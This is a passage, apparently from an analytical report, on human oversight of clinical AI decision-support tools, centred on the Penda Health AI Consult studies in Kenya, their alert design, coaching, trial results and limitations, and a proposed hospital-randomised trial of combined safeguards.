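Time spent per review is easy to collect from software logs. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on an insurance claim, as Cigna's reportedly did, can't have read the file. Long times are harder to interpret because the doctor may have left the file open while answering the phone. Detailed logs are also a form of surveillance, and staff given a minimum time can meet it without reading more carefully. A hospital could report times by ward and investigate only reviews too short for anyone to have read the case.

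These measures concern people in the loop. For people over the loop, a useful measure is the time from the first signal of a fault to the tool's suspension. Serious faults are rare, though, so a hospital might have one case in several years, and staff may disagree about which odd result was the first signal. The hospital can get more data from drills, by sending staff a simulated fault report and timing how long someone with authority takes to order a suspension.

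This measure can reward haste, so the hospital should count unnecessary suspensions as well as slow ones.

### Coloured alerts and coaching in Nairobi

The best-documented test of a combined arrangement took place at Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic chain. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) examines AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit. The clinician makes every decision and can disregard its advice.

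The first version of Penda's tool, in 2024, ran only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60 percent of visits. The 2025 version runs automatically whenever the clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis. A green tick means the tool found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it before continuing but need not change anything.

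Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how a yellow alert prompted clinical officer Vyonne Njeri to check the heart of a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. She heard a whoosh, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

The coloured alerts were the design mechanism, and Penda's main data mechanism was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last check of at least one section was red. The software also ran silently for clinicians without access to the tool, so Penda could calculate their rate too. In the first weeks, the rate was 35 to 40 percent in both groups, which suggests that the clinicians who saw the alerts often did not act on them.

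Penda responded with organisational measures. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others, managers praised clinicians who used it well, and each clinician learned their own "left in red" rate and how it compared with their peers'. The rate then fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 percent among those without it.

The study covered almost 40,000 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had it, then rated the notes from 5,666 visits. The table gives the relative reduction in errors among clinicians with the tool.

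| Type of error | First month, before coaching | Next seven weeks, with coaching |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (not significant) | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% (not significant) | 13% |

The figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57 to 49 per 100 visits during the coaching period, but patients did not clearly do better. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of those treated with the tool's help said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. This difference was not significant, and fewer than 40 percent of patients answered.

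The physicians judged care from written notes, and the tool prompted clinicians to write longer ones, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than in what happened to the patient. The physicians also often disagreed with each other. Their agreement on whether a visit contained a treatment error was 0.22, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis, selected the physician raters and employed seven of the 18 authors. The raters did not know which visits involved OpenAI's product, so they could not easily have favoured it. But OpenAI had a commercial interest in the results and helped decide how to analyse and present them, so an independent trial would be more convincing.

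The "left in red" rate is a kind of override rate and has the same weakness. The raters found treatment errors in 68 percent of visits where the tool's last treatment check was red, compared with 34 percent where it was green. Red alerts were therefore informative, but clinicians may have been right to leave some unresolved, and a green tick did not reliably mean good treatment. Coaching clinicians to reduce red alerts could teach them to write whatever clears the alert, so Penda would need to keep checking the rate against independent reviews.

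### Was it the tool or the coaching?

The larger effect during the coaching period suggests that the organisation around the tool mattered. However, during the first month Penda also adjusted the alert thresholds and made the tool respond faster, after managers watching clinicians at work saw that advice was arriving too late. Clinicians also gained practice. The study can't separate these causes, because no group used the improved tool without coaching during the same weeks.

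The larger reduction in treatment errors after the first month could also be due to chance. The published confidence intervals for the reduction are -3 to 11 percent in the first month and 7 to 18 percent afterwards. By a rough calculation, the difference falls just short of statistical significance. The effect on the choice of tests was slightly smaller with coaching than without it.

The study is good evidence that clinicians with this whole package wrote notes that physicians rated more highly. It does not show how much the coaching added, or whether coaching without AI would have worked. It also tested an AI that checks people's work, so its results may not apply to a radiologist who has to check an AI's work.

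### A later trial without extra incentives

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) began a randomised trial at Penda's 16 clinics four days after the first study ended (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They enrolled 9,691 patients and randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. They added no incentives or enforcement to promote its use.

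The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care and death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. Michigan Public reports this as a 23 percent decrease in failures, which could mislead readers because the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool.

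Expert reviewers again rated the notes more highly when clinicians had the tool. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74 percent higher, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71 percent higher. This suggests that the tool can improve notes without continued coaching. But some of the clinicians had probably been coached only weeks earlier. If the new randomisation moved any of them into the group without the tool, the trial may have underestimated the tool's effect.

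Clinicians in the trial were free to override the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 percent of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in only 20 percent, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent. The experts thought that 72 percent of these responses were not clinically justified. Clinicians in the trial often failed to act fully on good advice, whereas in many experiments on automation bias they accepted bad advice.

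Clinicians at Penda also let harmful advice into their final notes. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when the clinics used the earlier version of the tool. Physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. If the other 48 were missing because clinicians rejected them, clinicians caught about 42 percent. In 118 visits, the tool helped clinicians fully correct a risk in their own initial notes.

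An earlier audit by Penda's own quality team had found no harmful advice in 100 randomly chosen cases. If the true rate was close to the 7.8 percent found in the larger review, fewer than one in 1,000 audits of that size would find no harmful advice by chance. The two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards, or the tool's advice changed between the reviews. Either way, a hospital should be cautious about relying only on auditors who helped to introduce the tool.

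The randomised trial was more independent of OpenAI than the first study. The Gates Foundation funded it, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis, according to the funding and interest statements of Agweyu and colleagues. But OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical guidance to develop the tool, and two authors held stock options in Penda.

The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2 to 1 percent, but could easily miss a smaller benefit. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told the US broadcaster NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would require about 139,000 people. Enrolling that many at the trial's pace would take more than three years.

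### Which safeguards do researchers study?

Penda is unusual because its researchers studied how the organisation helped make the tool work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, the 2026 scoping review, counted how many of its 140 studies proposed each kind of safeguard.

| Safeguard | Type of mechanism | Studies that proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations of the AI's output | Design | 24 |
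| Training for users | Organisational | 14 |
| Ways to contest or override an output | Design | 11 |
| Defined roles, escalation routes and rules | Organisational | 6 |
| Records of when and how AI influenced a decision | Data | 6 |
| Monitoring for drift and quality | Data | 6 |

Organisational measures other than training appear in only 4 percent of the studies, and so do both kinds of data mechanism. Only 11 of the 140 studies were designed to examine how organisations put AI into practice. The review also found that researchers often discussed accountability and patient safety but rarely evaluated them.

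Few of the studies could have distinguished ward A from ward B. Of the 57 that measured trust in the AI, 41 recorded how people said they felt about it, and only six measured whether people's trust matched the AI's accuracy. About 86 percent of all the studies reported positive results, but these included faster work and user satisfaction, so they are weak evidence that oversight prevents harm.

The review did not specifically search for reports outside academic databases, so it may have missed hospitals' own evaluations. Even so, researchers have clearly studied organisational safeguards less than explanations.

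### How to test an override against combined safeguards

A decisive trial would give every hospital the same AI tool and the same power to override it. One group would have only the override. The other would also have all three mechanisms: a better interface with an easy way to disagree, regular monitoring with follow-up of missed diagnoses, and a named owner with protected time and the power to suspend the tool.

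The trial would have to randomise whole hospitals, because a committee that suspends a tool affects every patient in the hospital. MASAI could randomise individual women because it changed who read each mammogram. The trial would also need to last at least a year, because in a shorter one the tools might not drift or receive updates, and the monitoring would have nothing to detect.

Combined safeguards require extra staff time, which might improve care even if the safeguards themselves had no effect. A third group of hospitals could have only an override but receive the same amount of money to spend on more clinicians. If the hospitals with combined safeguards also did better than this group, the benefit would be hard to attribute to staffing alone.

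The trial's main outcome should be the share of final decisions that are wrong, as judged by auditors who don't know which group a hospital is in. The auditors should check accepted outputs, rejected outputs and cases in which the tool raised no alert. The trial should also track deaths and complications, although it might be too small to detect a difference between groups. It would use planted errors to measure how well reviewers catch mistakes, and drills to measure how quickly each hospital can suspend the tool.

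Suppose that 4 percent of decisions are wrong with an override alone and 3 percent with combined safeguards. If all decisions were independent, auditors would need to check about 5,300 in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. But decisions in the same hospital tend to resemble one another because they involve the same staff, equipment and population. If this similarity, known as the intraclass correlation, is 0.01 and auditors check 500 decisions per hospital, the number needed in each group is:

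5,300 × (1 + 499 × 0.01) ≈ 31,700

That is about 64 hospitals per group, or 192 across all three. Checking ten times as many decisions in each hospital would reduce the number only to about 54 per group, so money would be better spent on recruiting hospitals than on larger audits. At two minutes per decision, auditing the trial's roughly 95,000 decisions would take nearly 3,200 hours, or twice that if two experts judged each one.

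Even this trial would not show which of the three mechanisms caused any effect. Testing every combination would take eight groups, and some combinations make little sense, such as a dashboard that nobody is assigned to read. A cheaper first step would be to repeat the Penda study with three groups of clinicians: one without the tool, one with the tool alone, and one with the tool and coaching. The groups should work at different clinics where possible, so that coached clinicians don't pass on what they learn to the others.

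The group with only an override raises an ethical problem. If the researchers' audits show that a tool has started to miss bleeds at one of these hospitals, they can't withhold this to protect the experiment. A similar problem arose at Penda, where software hidden from the clinician raised several red alerts about a young adult with chest pain. The patient died, and reviewers thought the alerts might have prevented the death if the clinician had seen and followed them.

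An independent safety board could monitor the results and warn a hospital once a fault exceeds a preset limit. This would make the override look somewhat safer than it is in ordinary use, because most hospitals have no such board. The researchers could partly correct for this by recording how long the hospital had missed each fault before the board warned it.

From August 2028, when the AI Act's monitoring and oversight duties begin to apply to medical devices, a hospital could not lawfully rely on an override alone. A European trial that started after that would have to compare the legal minimum with stronger safeguards, such as guaranteed review time and regular tests with planted errors.
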